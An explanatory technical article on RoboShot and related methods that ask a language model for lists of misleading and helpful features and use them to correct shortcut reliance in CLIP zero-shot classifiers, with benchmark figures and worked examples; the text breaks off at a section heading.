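# Using a language model's lists of harmful and helpful features to make zero-shot classifiers more robust

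## Zero-shot classifiers, shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

Most image classifiers learn to sort pictures into classes from thousands of labelled examples. A zero-shot classifier gets no training on the task. Its user writes a short text for each class, and the classifier outputs the class whose text best matches the picture. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's predictions often depend on things that merely tend to accompany a class, such as the water behind a duck.

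Since 2023 researchers have tried to correct this by asking a language model which features of the task are misleading and which truly distinguish the classes. They turn the answers into directions in the space where CLIP compares pictures with texts, then weaken the misleading directions or strengthen the helpful ones. They don't have to label pictures or retrain CLIP.

### How CLIP classifies a picture

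CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for texts. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers, in a shared space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks together to match images with their texts, using 400 million pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N real pairs and lowered it for the other N² − N possible combinations. As a result, the embedding of a photograph of a dog lies close to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog".

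Classification reuses that closeness. The user writes a class prompt for each class, for example "a waterbird" and "a landbird". If f(x) is the embedding of picture x and g(t_i) is the embedding of the class prompt t_i, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{i} \; \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_i)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_i)\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two embeddings, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them. Radford and colleagues also convert the similarities into probabilities, which does not change which class scores highest. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still uses the same rule.

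The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ordinary classifiers train on. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the text prompt. Using the sentence "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%.

When there are two classes, let c⁰ and c¹ be the embeddings of their prompts, scaled to length one, and let x be the picture's embedding. The classifier predicts class 1 when x·c⁰ < x·c¹, which is the same as x·(c¹ − c⁰) > 0. The prediction therefore depends only on x's component along c¹ − c⁰. Any feature of the picture that has a component along this direction pushes the prediction toward one of the classes, whether or not the feature has to do with the bird.

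### Shortcuts

A shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature, is a feature that correlates with a class in the data but does not define it. A core feature is one that defines the class. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models With Foundation Models* (Adila and Sala) gives the example of cows. Most photographs of cows show pasture, so a model can learn to associate cows with green and misclassify a cow on a beach.

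The usual test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The bird's shape is a core feature, and the background is the shortcut.

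A zero-shot classifier is not trained on that dataset, so if CLIP's predictions follow the background, it learned to do this from the 400 million image-text pairs from the web that it was trained on.

Zero-shot classifiers follow shortcuts. In *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, the paper that introduced the RoboShot method, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP ViT-B-32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, on Waterbirds. The model's average accuracy was 80.7%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 27.9%. Random guessing would give 50%, so something in these pictures pushed the model towards the wrong class.

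The same paper shows how this can happen with a toy calculation. Suppose that water and land are opposite directions in the embedding space, that waterbird and landbird are also opposite directions, and that the two pairs are at right angles. A landbird over water might then have the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird. The class prompts' embeddings also include some background, with "waterbird" at 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird and "landbird" at 0.4 land + 0.6 landbird. The image's dot product with "waterbird" is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1, and with "landbird" it is −0.1. The image is therefore classified as a waterbird, even though the bird has more weight than the background in both class prompts.

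These numbers are invented, but measurements on CLIP show a similar pattern. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, compared class prompts with prompts that describe only the background. The landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the land prompt and 0.66 with the water prompt, while the waterbird prompt had similarities of 0.65 and 0.70. Even these small differences can matter, because the decision rule uses only differences in similarity.

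There is also evidence that the embedding contains the information about the bird and that the background interferes with it. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 72.27% on the original pictures and 91.12% with the backgrounds removed, while its average accuracy barely changed.

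### Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap

A group is one combination of class and shortcut value, such as "waterbird on land". Waterbirds has four groups. If Acc_g is the share of pictures in group g that the classifier gets right, the three usual measures are

$$\text{Avg} = \sum_g w_g\,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{WG} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{Gap} = \text{Avg} - \text{WG}$$

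where the weights w_g add up to one. For CLIP ViT-B-32 on Waterbirds the gap is 80.7 − 27.9 = 52.8 points.

Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the skewed training set, not its share of the test set. This can change the result a lot. A classifier that gets 90% right when bird and background match and 30% right when they don't would score 60% if every image in the balanced test set counted equally. With the training-set weights of 95% and 5%, it would score 87%. This average measures accuracy under conditions where the shortcut nearly always works, so it can stay high even when the classifier does badly on an entire group.

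The gap between average and worst-group accuracy means little without both accuracies, because it shrinks when the worst group improves but also when the average falls. Random guessing, for example, has a gap of zero.

Baselines also differ between papers. For the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, without any correction, Adila and colleagues report 88.7% average accuracy and 27.3% worst-group accuracy, while Chuang and colleagues report 84.4% and 45.3%. Different class prompts are a likely reason for the 18-point gap in worst-group accuracy, because CLIP is sensitive to their wording, though other details of the set-up may also contribute. A method's gain is therefore meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper.

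Despite these problems, the measures and the main datasets have stayed in use. *PRISM* (2025), a later method that also uses guidance from a language model, still uses Waterbirds and CelebA. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports average and worst-group accuracy too, and adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so some of the original labels were evidently wrong.

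### The other datasets

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues used, 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

PACS and VLCS differ slightly in that their groups are kinds of picture rather than values of one nameable shortcut. PACS has seven classes, including dogs, giraffes, guitars and houses, and its groups are art, cartoons, photos and sketches. VLCS has five classes (bird, car, chair, dog and person), and its groups are the four older photo collections its pictures come from. A low worst-group score on either dataset shows that the classifier performs poorly on one style or source, but not necessarily that it uses a particular misleading feature.

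CXR14 is a dataset of chest X-rays. The task in the RoboShot paper is to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The paper's two groups are the two classes, with and without pneumothorax, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two class accuracies. The paper names no shortcut, so there is no known shortcut against which to check a language model's list.

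Three other datasets do have known shortcuts. UrbanCars contains pictures of cars and has two shortcuts, so a method can fix one and leave the other. In BAR, the task is to identify the action in a picture, and the shortcut is the place where the action usually happens. In BFFHQ, the task is to predict a person's age from their face, and the shortcut is gender.

### Where the idea came from

Training with the right labels can greatly reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network that reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. When they instead trained a network to minimise the loss on its worst group, and stopped early, it reached 93.2% and 86.0%. But this method requires knowing the group of every training picture, and the appeal of a zero-shot classifier is that nobody has to collect such data.

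The alternative, deleting a named direction from an embedding, is older than CLIP. Chuang and colleagues credit it to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used it in 2016 to remove gender from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The title of the 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, gives an example of the associations they wanted to remove.

Chuang and colleagues applied the technique to CLIP in February 2023. They wrote prompts for the shortcut by hand, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and subtracted the component along those prompts' embeddings from each class prompt's embedding, leaving the image embeddings unchanged. A second version added a calibration step that brings together the embeddings of prompts that differ only in the shortcut, such as a male and a female doctor. On Waterbirds with CLIP ResNet-50, another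 version of CLIP, subtraction alone raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 48.1%, and adding calibration raised it to 74.0%. Both versions require someone to know the shortcut in advance.

Language models offered a way to do without that person. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) gave a language model the names and descriptions of a task's variables and used its common-sense judgements as prior knowledge, for example to select features or to infer which variable causes which. The paper was not about image embeddings, but it suggested that a language model may provide useful information about a task before anyone has looked at the data.

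RoboShot combined the two lines of work. Dyah Adila, Changho Shin, Linrong Cai and Frederic Sala, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, released the paper in September 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. RoboShot requires only a description of the task. A language model uses it to list harmful features, which mislead the classifier, and helpful features, which truly distinguish the classes. CLIP's text encoder turns the entries into directions in the embedding space. RoboShot then subtracts the picture embedding's components along the harmful directions (removal) and adds its components along the helpful directions a second time (boosting). Unlike the method of Chuang and colleagues, RoboShot uses helpful features and doesn't need a human to name the shortcut.

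Whether this works on a given task depends on whether the harmful list contains the real shortcut and the helpful list contains real core features. It also depends on whether acting on the lists helps, which is a separate question.

Naming the correct shortcut does not guarantee that removing it will improve worst-group accuracy. Gender is the known shortcut in CelebA, yet when Chuang and colleagues subtracted it from the class prompts of CLIP ViT-L/14 without calibration, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.1%. The wording used to describe a shortcut can have a much larger effect. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* applied projections built from descriptions of the background, the correct shortcut in Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy started at 35.67%. The broad descriptions "land" and "waterbody" lowered it to 17.45%,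 while narrower ones, such as "ocean", "lake" and "bamboo forest", raised it to 46.57%.

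## Asking the language model for the two lists

RoboShot starts by asking a language model two questions, one for the harmful list and one for the helpful list. For Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues' harmful question is "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" The helpful question has the same form but asks for the "true characteristics" of the two kinds of bird. Their example answers are "water background" and "land background" for the harmful list, and "short beak" and "long beak" for the helpful list. The prompts include no pictures and no information about which pictures CLIP gets wrong.

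### The wording of the questions

Adila and colleagues tried four language models on the image datasets and adapted the prompts to each. The words in brackets stand for the class names.

| Language model | Prompt for the harmful list | Prompt for the helpful list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "List the biased/spurious differences between [classes]." | "List the true visual differences between [classes]." |
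| LLaMA | "List the biased/spurious characteristics of [class]" | "List the visual characteristics of [class]" |
| GPT-2 and Flan-T5 | "[class] typically"; "[class] usually" | Six stems, including "[class] are", "a [class] is", "Stereotype of [class]" and "Typical characteristic of [class]" |

The researchers gave ChatGPT all the classes at once and asked it to compare them, but they gave LLaMA one class at a time. GPT-2 can only continue a text, so they wrote sentence stems for it to complete. They used the same stems for Flan-T5.

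The stems don't separate misleading features from real ones well. "Landbirds typically" could continue with "live in forests" or with "have short beaks". The stems for the helpful list are hardly different, and one of them, "Stereotype of [class]", seems to belong with the harmful list. A core feature can therefore easily end up on both lists. RoboShot removes harmful features first, so nothing would be left of that feature to boost.

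Worst-group accuracy was lower with GPT-2 and Flan-T5 than with ChatGPT on all four image datasets in the comparison. But the prompts also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weaker models from that of the weaker prompts.

The word "visual" in the ChatGPT prompt probably matters too. Without it, ChatGPT might list differences between waterbirds and landbirds in diet or migration, which a photograph rarely shows. CLIP's text encoder would still produce an embedding for a phrase like "eats fish", even if the phrase didn't help classify the image.

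Another option is to avoid the word "spurious". Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, look for shortcuts in multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. They ask GPT-4 which objects or background elements commonly appear in images of a given object. This is a plain question about pictures, and GPT-4 doesn't have to judge in the same breath whether a feature is misleading. That judgement comes afterwards, in several steps:

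- They start with 32 candidates for each class, reduce the words to their dictionary forms and delete duplicates.
- They drop any candidate that shares a word with the name of the object.
- They ask GPT-4 further questions to filter out parts of the object itself, such as "screen" for "laptop", and things that are hard to detect in a picture, such as "sunlight".

The last filter is needed because an object detector must find every remaining candidate in real pictures. RoboShot has no detector, so its user could keep "sunlight". The answers to the question would also probably leave out gender, the shortcut in CelebA, because it is neither an object nor a background.

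The helpful list has the opposite problem, because a language model asked to describe a class may include things that merely surround the object. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), which studies classifiers that use such descriptions, tries three extra instructions to prevent this: "Only focus on ___ itself", "Imagine you are an expert of ___" and "Do not describe other than ___". Each can go before or after the main question. The second could easily backfire with birds, since bird experts use habitat to identify them.

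ChatGPT may give a different list when asked the same question again, and a single accuracy figure doesn't include that variation. Adila and colleagues state that their main results involve no randomness, which is true of the arithmetic once the lists are fixed.

### Pairing the answers

RoboShot normally uses list entries in pairs, and a good pair consists of two values of one feature. For example, RoboShot embeds "water background" and "land background" with CLIP's text encoder and takes the difference between the two embeddings as the text direction. Because both phrases describe a background, the subtraction should cancel most of what they share and leave mainly the contrast between water and land.

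ChatGPT's answers fit this scheme because it is asked how the classes differ. LLaMA is asked about each class separately, which gives two lists whose entries a person or program has to pair. If "forest background" from the landbird list is paired with "swimming" from the waterbird list, the difference between the two entries mixes a place with an activity.

It doesn't matter which entry belongs to which class. Swapping the two entries turns the text direction v into −v, and the component of a picture's embedding x along it stays the same:

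$$\frac{x\cdot(-v)}{(-v)\cdot(-v)}\,(-v) \;=\; \frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

So RoboShot makes the same correction even if the language model is wrong about whether waterbirds have the long beaks or the short ones. But it does matter whether beak length distinguishes the classes at all, which is doubtful, since hummingbirds are landbirds with long beaks. Adila and colleagues conclude from their measurements that useful helpful features are hard to get for Waterbirds, and that language models can describe the relevant visual features more easily for CelebA.

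With more than two classes, RoboShot combines the entries of every class with those of every other class. The seven classes of PACS form 21 pairs, and the five classes of VLCS form 10. If each PACS class had five entries and each entry were combined with every entry of the other classes, there would be 21 × 25 = 525 text directions. Many of these would point almost the same way, and others would compare unrelated things, such as a giraffe's neck and a guitar's strings. RoboShot therefore reduces the directions to a smaller perpendicular set before using them. Otherwise, boosting can push an embedding many times in nearly the same direction.

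### Scene descriptions instead of pairs

*PRISM* uses two prompts and no list of helpful features. The first prompt asks for a list of possible bias attributes "associated with the following zero-shot classification using CLIP", followed by the class prompts. The second gives the language model the classes and the attributes it named, and asks for a chosen number of scene descriptions. Each description uses \*class\* and \*attribute\* as placeholders. The second prompt also includes one worked example, about pandas and camels with bamboo and desert.

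A program can then fill the slots with every combination of class and attribute. Suppose the language model writes "a \*class\* resting near \*attribute\*". If the classes are waterbird and landbird and the attributes are a lake and a forest, this template gives four descriptions, including "a waterbird resting near a forest". In general, n templates, K classes and A attributes give n × K × A descriptions.

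A language model that writes scenes freely would probably put most waterbirds on lakes, so its descriptions would contain the same shortcut they should help to remove. Filling the slots mechanically instead makes each class appear with each attribute equally often. It also removes the need to match entries in pairs, but it works badly for attributes that only make sense with one class.

*PRISM* learns its correction from these descriptions. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, skips the second prompt and uses the attributes directly. Both versions have a single conversation with the language model, before classifying any pictures. The supplement to *PRISM* contrasts this with BendVLM, a 2024 method that is slower and more expensive because it queries a language model repeatedly during classification.

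### What the language model is told

RoboShot gives the language model a "task description", as Adila and colleagues call it, which in their image prompts is essentially the class names. *PRISM* adds only that the task is zero-shot classification with CLIP. Neither prompt includes any information about where the images came from.

*PRISM* suggests why class names might be enough. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. If "desert" often follows "camel" in its training text, it will give "desert" a high probability after "camel", whether or not deserts help define a camel. CLIP may well have learned the same association from its own training texts. If so, the language model's own bias makes it useful for finding CLIP's.

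The paper tests this by having CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places, in addition to the Waterbirds pictures. Worst-group accuracy was similar, at 33.1% for the descriptions and 38.3% for the pictures, but the accuracies of the individual groups differed more. On the descriptions, accuracy was low in both groups where the bird and the place don't match (33.1% and 41.9%) and at least 96.8% in the other two, which is the pattern a background shortcut would produce. On the pictures, accuracy was 38.3% in one mismatched group but 87.6% in the other, and only 59.8% in one of the matching groups. CLIP's results on the descriptions therefore show the background shortcut clearly, but they don't predict which pictures it will get wrong.

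Waterbirds is also an unusually easy case for a method that starts from class names. The names "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the two values of the shortcut, so a language model can produce "water background" and "land background" with almost no knowledge of birds or photographs. For everyday objects, general knowledge may make the shortcut nearly as easy to guess. Most people could guess that fire hydrants go with streets, and Hosseini and colleagues found that the multimodal model Llama-3.2 recognised them 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses.

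Other shortcuts depend on how the data was collected. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (VLMs are vision-language models, such as CLIP), mention classifiers that were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on hospital-specific markers. The word "pneumonia" gives no hint of this shortcut, but a sentence saying that most of the positive X-rays came from one hospital would make it much easier to guess. Only somebody who knows the dataset's history could write that sentence, but they wouldn't need any labelled pictures.

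The form of the question can also lead the language model to leave out a shortcut. The groups in PACS are styles of picture, and a language model is unlikely to mention sketches when asked how dogs differ from guitars. RoboShot's question for Amazon product reviews has the same weakness. It asks for "the biased differences between good and bad amazon reviews", but the paper measures accuracy on groups defined by product category, such as books and pet supplies. An additional question about how pictures or reviews within one class differ would suit these datasets better.

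Captions are a third source of information. Several earlier methods cited by Hosseini and colleagues use a multimodal model to describe a set of pictures, then count which objects often occur together. Because captions are based on the actual pictures, they can reveal a shortcut that nobody would have guessed, but only if they include it. A caption may leave out a small hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray, for example. Captioning also requires pictures from the task and computing time to describe them. Hosseini and colleagues need neither because they ask GPT-4 directly, and they suggest that an easily changed prompt may also produce more varied candidates.

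CLIP learned its shortcuts from the web, which a language model's training text also covers. But a shortcut only causes errors if the feature varies in the pictures CLIP has to classify, and captions show whether it does. It would make sense to get candidate features from both the language model's general knowledge and the captions, and keep the ones that appear in at least some of the pictures.

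Switching to another language model is less likely to make up for missing information. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4's candidates overlapped substantially with those of other language models, such as Gemini. They reasonably take this as a sign that their results don't depend on the choice of model, but overlapping lists may also leave out the same things. In *PRISM*, however, the choice of language model greatly affected the corrected classifier's accuracy.

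### How many entries to ask for

As Adila and colleagues increased the number of text directions in RoboShot, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy both rose almost linearly. Their theory predicts that the rise will eventually stop. The harmful concepts in the embedding space span a subspace, meaning all the directions made by combining them, and the helpful concepts span another. Once the text directions cover both subspaces, further directions add nothing new.

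They checked this in a simulation with 36 dimensions, 12 each for harmful, helpful and neutral concepts. Each simulated text direction pointed mainly at one harmful or helpful concept, with some random noise added. They added directions until every such concept had one, and then drew further directions for the same concepts. Accuracy improved until the number of directions equalled the number of dimensions in the harmful and helpful subspaces, and then levelled off.

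The simulation makes long lists look safer than they are. Every simulated direction approximates a concept that really is harmful or helpful, and extra directions only repeat concepts already covered. A real language model may start adding features that are not harmful or helpful once it has listed the ones that are. We also don't know how many dimensions the harmful subspace has for a real task, so the theory can't be used to choose how many features to ask for.

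*PRISM* achieved its highest worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA with an intermediate number of scene descriptions. According to the paper, too few descriptions give too little guidance, while too many may weaken the signal that tells the classes apart. Finding the best number for a new task would take pictures with known classes and shortcut values, which the method's intended users don't have.

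Hosseini and colleagues can start with 32 candidates per class because they test each remaining candidate on pictures and keep the one with the largest effect. RoboShot uses every entry in its lists without testing any, so each additional entry is riskier than in their method.

A long list can also describe one feature better. CLIP's embedding of "land" contains traces of things that often accompany land, such as sky and cattle. In a separate experiment, Adila and colleagues asked a language model for an exhaustive list of concepts related to "land" and averaged their embeddings, hoping that the traces would cancel out. They first tried this on four colours and the concept "square", collecting 100 images for each from Google. The averaged embedding was closer to the images than the original in all five cases, but the differences were small. The largest gain was for blue, where cosine similarity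 rose from 0.213 to 0.229.

The effect was much larger on Waterbirds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 29.6% without correction. Removing the direction built from the single words "land" and "water" raised it to 31.5%, while removing the one built from the averaged embeddings raised it to 55.1%. However, average accuracy was lower with the averaged embeddings, at 78.8% compared with 87.1% for the single words. If someone already knows the shortcut, asking a language model for many related words may be more useful than asking it for more shortcuts.

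### Lists that no language model wrote

In that last experiment the researchers chose "land" and "water" themselves, because they knew the shortcut in Waterbirds. The language model only supplied related words, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would have found the shortcut on its own.

The same is true of two of the nine datasets in the RoboShot paper. CivilComments contains online comments labeled as toxic or not, and HateXplain contains texts labeled as offensive or normal. In both, the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. Adila and colleagues built the harmful directions for these datasets from annotations of the groups each text mentions, instead of asking a language model. The same annotations define the groups on which the paper measures worst-group accuracy, so the harmful list was in effect an expert list that was certain to include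 the relevant shortcuts.

For the other two text datasets, Amazon reviews and Gender Bias, ChatGPT did write the harmful list. (RoboShot used no helpful list for text, because the line between harmful and helpful features was less clear there than for images.) The paper reports results with two models that turn text into embeddings, BERT and Ada:

| Dataset | Source of the harmful list | Change in worst-group accuracy, BERT | Change in worst-group accuracy, Ada |
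|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Annotations | +9.0 points | +1.7 points |
| HateXplain | Annotations | +14.0 points | +6.8 points |
| Amazon | ChatGPT | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Gender Bias | ChatGPT | +1.2 points | +0.1 points |

All the larger gains come from the datasets with annotations, but the datasets differ in other ways too. In Gender Bias, for example, the groups are the classes themselves, male and female, so there is no separate shortcut to name, and BERT's worst-group accuracy was already 83.7% before any correction. Still, these text results are evidence that removal can work when the list is right, though they hardly show that ChatGPT can write such a list.

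Some recent work doesn't ask a language model for the lists. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe cues from language models as unreliable and inconsistent, citing *PRISM* among other papers, and write that RoboShot inherits this fragility. Their method assumes that the user already has a text prompt for every value of the shortcut, and it also needs a small set of reference pictures.

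## Turning the lists into directions, then removing and boosting them

RoboShot doesn't use the language model again once it has the two lists. It computes the text directions once per task, then applies them to each picture's embedding using arithmetic.

### From two phrases to one direction

Let s¹ and s² be two paired entries and g CLIP's text encoder. RoboShot scales the difference between their embeddings to length one:

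$$v = \frac{g(s^1) - g(s^2)}{\|g(s^1) - g(s^2)\|}$$

The subtraction cancels what the two phrases share, along with a component common to all text embeddings. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of black-box models, describes each text embedding as a fixed centre μ_text, the same for all texts, plus an offset for the concept. Image embeddings have a different centre, μ_img. The embedding of "water background" therefore includes μ_text, which has nothing to do with water, and subtracting another text embedding removes it. This description applies to embeddings before CLIP scales them to length one, so the cancellation is exact only then.

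Chuang and colleagues don't take such a difference. They put the embeddings of their shortcut prompts into the columns of a matrix A and multiply each class prompt's embedding by

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

This removes everything that combinations of the prompts can express, including what they have in common, whereas RoboShot removes only their differences.

The difference between two phrases' embeddings can be an unreliable direction, though. If two embeddings of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their difference has a length of only √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45. Scaling it to length one more than doubles it, which also more than doubles the effect of any accidental difference in wording between the phrases.

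### One picture, step by step

Before processing any images, RoboShot makes the harmful directions perpendicular to one another, then does the same for the helpful directions. It uses QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, and a triangular matrix R. The first column of Q is the first direction. The second is the second direction minus its component along the first, scaled to length one. Each later column is found the same way, by subtracting the components along all earlier columns and rescaling. The new directions span the same subspace as the old ones.

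The algorithm then takes the picture's embedding x and the class prompts' embeddings c⁰ and c¹, and works as follows:

1. For each harmful direction v, replace x with x − (x·v / v·v) v, then divide x by its length.
2. For each helpful direction u, replace x with x + (x·u / u·u) u.
3. Predict class 1 if x·c⁰ < x·c¹, and class 0 otherwise.

The component of x along v is v multiplied by x·v / v·v. Subtracting it from x leaves no component along v. Adding x's component along u, computed the same way, doubles that component.

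Dividing by the length in step 1 doesn't affect the prediction. All the later steps are linear, so halving x would halve all the class scores and leave their order unchanged. For the same reason, skipping this division after boosting, as the algorithm does, doesn't affect the prediction either.

On their conference poster, Adila and colleagues credit the removal step to Bolukbasi and colleagues and to a 2023 paper by Aboagye and colleagues on "iterative orthogonalization". Those methods are meant to remove every trace of an unwanted concept from embeddings. RoboShot only needs to shrink the harmful components enough for the helpful ones to decide the prediction, as Adila and Sala explain in their blog post.

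### The landbird over water

The RoboShot paper works through each step with a numerical toy example in which the classifier mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird. In terms of water and landbird alone, the picture is x = 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, the waterbird prompt is 0.4 water − 0.6 landbird, and the landbird prompt is −0.4 water + 0.6 landbird.

Adila and colleagues give the harmful direction a small flaw, as a real one would have, by mixing in a little of the bird: v = 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird. Then

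$$x\cdot v = 0.7\times0.9 + 0.3\times0.1 = 0.66, \qquad v\cdot v = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$$

so x contains 0.66 / 0.82 ≈ 0.805 copies of v. Subtracting them gives

$$\hat{x} = (0.7 - 0.7244)\,\text{water} + (0.3 - 0.0805)\,\text{landbird} = -0.0244\,\text{water} + 0.2195\,\text{landbird}$$

The helpful direction has the opposite flaw: u = 0.1 water + 0.9 landbird. Now x̂·u = 0.1951 and u·u = 0.82, so boosting adds 0.238 copies of u. The paper leaves out the division by length, and so does this table:

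| Stage | Water | Landbird | Score for waterbird | Score for landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| After removal | −0.0244 | 0.2195 | −0.1415 | 0.1415 |
| After boosting | −0.0006 | 0.4337 | −0.2604 | 0.2604 |

Removal alone corrects the prediction. It also reduced the picture's bird component by about a quarter, because v contained some landbird. Removing a pure water direction would have left that component at 0.3.

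Before removal, the classifier recognises a landbird over water only if the landbird component is more than two-thirds as large as the water component. After removal, the landbird component only has to be more than one-ninth as large. The classifier would still mislabel a picture with a water component of 0.95 and a landbird component of 0.05, perhaps a tiny bird on a big lake, as a waterbird.

Boosting nearly doubles the winning score, but only because it makes the embedding about twice as long. With length divided out, the cosine similarity with the landbird prompt falls from 0.89 to 0.83. It falls because removal had left a trace of land in the embedding, which the landbird prompt also contains, and boosting cancelled most of it. A two-dimensional example can't show boosting at its best, because only one dimension is left once v is removed. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions,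 so boosting can strengthen beak shape relative to everything else in the picture.

Removal also affects pictures with the expected background. A landbird over land, with the embedding 0.7 land + 0.3 landbird, scores 0.46 for landbird before removal and 0.24 afterwards. The answer is still right, but the background no longer raises the score.

This holds generally. Call the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong class the margin, and let c⁺ and c⁻ be the two class prompts' embeddings. Removing a direction v of length one changes the margin by

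$$-(x\cdot v)\,\big(v\cdot(c^+ - c^-)\big)$$

If v captures the background, the two factors have the same sign when the background fits the class, so removing v lowers the margin. When the background doesn't fit, they have opposite signs and removing v raises the margin. Adila and colleagues found this pattern in the margins of pictures from both Waterbirds and CelebA. Removal therefore lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and raises it on unusual ones, so average accuracy can rise or fall.

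The image centre μ_img complicates this a little. It is part of every picture's embedding, so x·v includes the constant μ_img·v, whatever the background. Removing v therefore corrects for each picture's background but also shifts the scores of all pictures by the same amount towards one of the classes. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), which uses a similar subtraction against hallucinations in vision-language models, subtracts a mean of text embeddings from the picture's embedding before computing the component to remove, so a constant part along each direction stays in place. Neither choice is obviously right for classification, since the shift can help one class and hurt the other.

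### Correcting the picture or the class prompts

RoboShot changes the picture's embedding, while Chuang and colleagues change the class prompts' embeddings. For removal, this difference matters less than it seems. With v of length one, the corrected picture's score is

$$\big(x - (x\cdot v)v\big)\cdot c \;=\; x\cdot c - (x\cdot v)(v\cdot c)$$

Swapping x and c doesn't change the right-hand side, so removing v from the class prompt alone gives the same score. Removing v from both does too, because the class prompt's component along v doesn't affect the score once the picture has no component along v.

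The toy example confirms this. Removing v from the landbird prompt turns it into −0.0707 water + 0.6366 landbird. The new prompt's dot product is 0.1415 with both the original picture and the corrected one.

With several harmful directions, the directions must be perpendicular for correcting both sides to give the same result as correcting one. RoboShot's QR step makes them perpendicular. Without it, the result of removing the directions one after another would also depend on the order.

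These equalities also hold only for dot products, and many programs scale embeddings to length one before comparing them. Scaling the picture's embedding doesn't change the prediction, because it multiplies every class score by the same factor. But removal may shorten the landbird prompt's embedding more than the waterbird prompt's, and scaling both back to length one would then raise the landbird scores more. Rescaling can therefore change predictions, so anyone who edits class prompts has to decide whether to do it.

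Boosting only the picture gives the score x·c + (x·u)(u·c), which doubles the part of the score that comes from u. Boosting both the picture and the class prompt makes that part four times its original size. The RoboShot paper's text describes shaping both input and class embeddings, but its algorithm changes only the input. This mismatch affects the score for boosting but not for removal, because removing u from the picture alone gives the same score as removing it from both.

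All of RoboShot's edits can be made to the class prompts instead of the pictures, if the order is reversed so that each prompt is first boosted along the helpful directions and then stripped of the harmful ones. The dot products with the unchanged pictures are then exactly what RoboShot would compute, up to a factor for each picture that is the same for all classes. For Waterbirds, this means editing two class prompts instead of 5,794 test pictures. RoboShot therefore still produces an ordinary zero-shot classifier that compares pictures with one fixed vector per class, and these vectors are better than the original ones if the lists are good.

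Hasanebrahimi and colleagues object that linear projections distort the geometry of the embedding space. CLIP's embeddings lie on an ellipsoidal shell, with common kinds of image near the middle and rare ones further out, and projected images no longer fit that shape. This could be a problem for a method that measures distances between images, as theirs does. But it can't by itself harm RoboShot's predictions, because the same predictions can be made without changing the image embeddings. The risk for RoboShot is that projection removes information the classes need.

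Adila and colleagues plotted the embeddings of Waterbirds pictures before and after correction. CLIP's corrected embeddings ended up far from the originals, and its worst-group accuracy rose. The corrected embeddings from ALIGN, a similar model from Google, stayed among the originals, and worst-group accuracy fell.

### When harmful and helpful directions overlap

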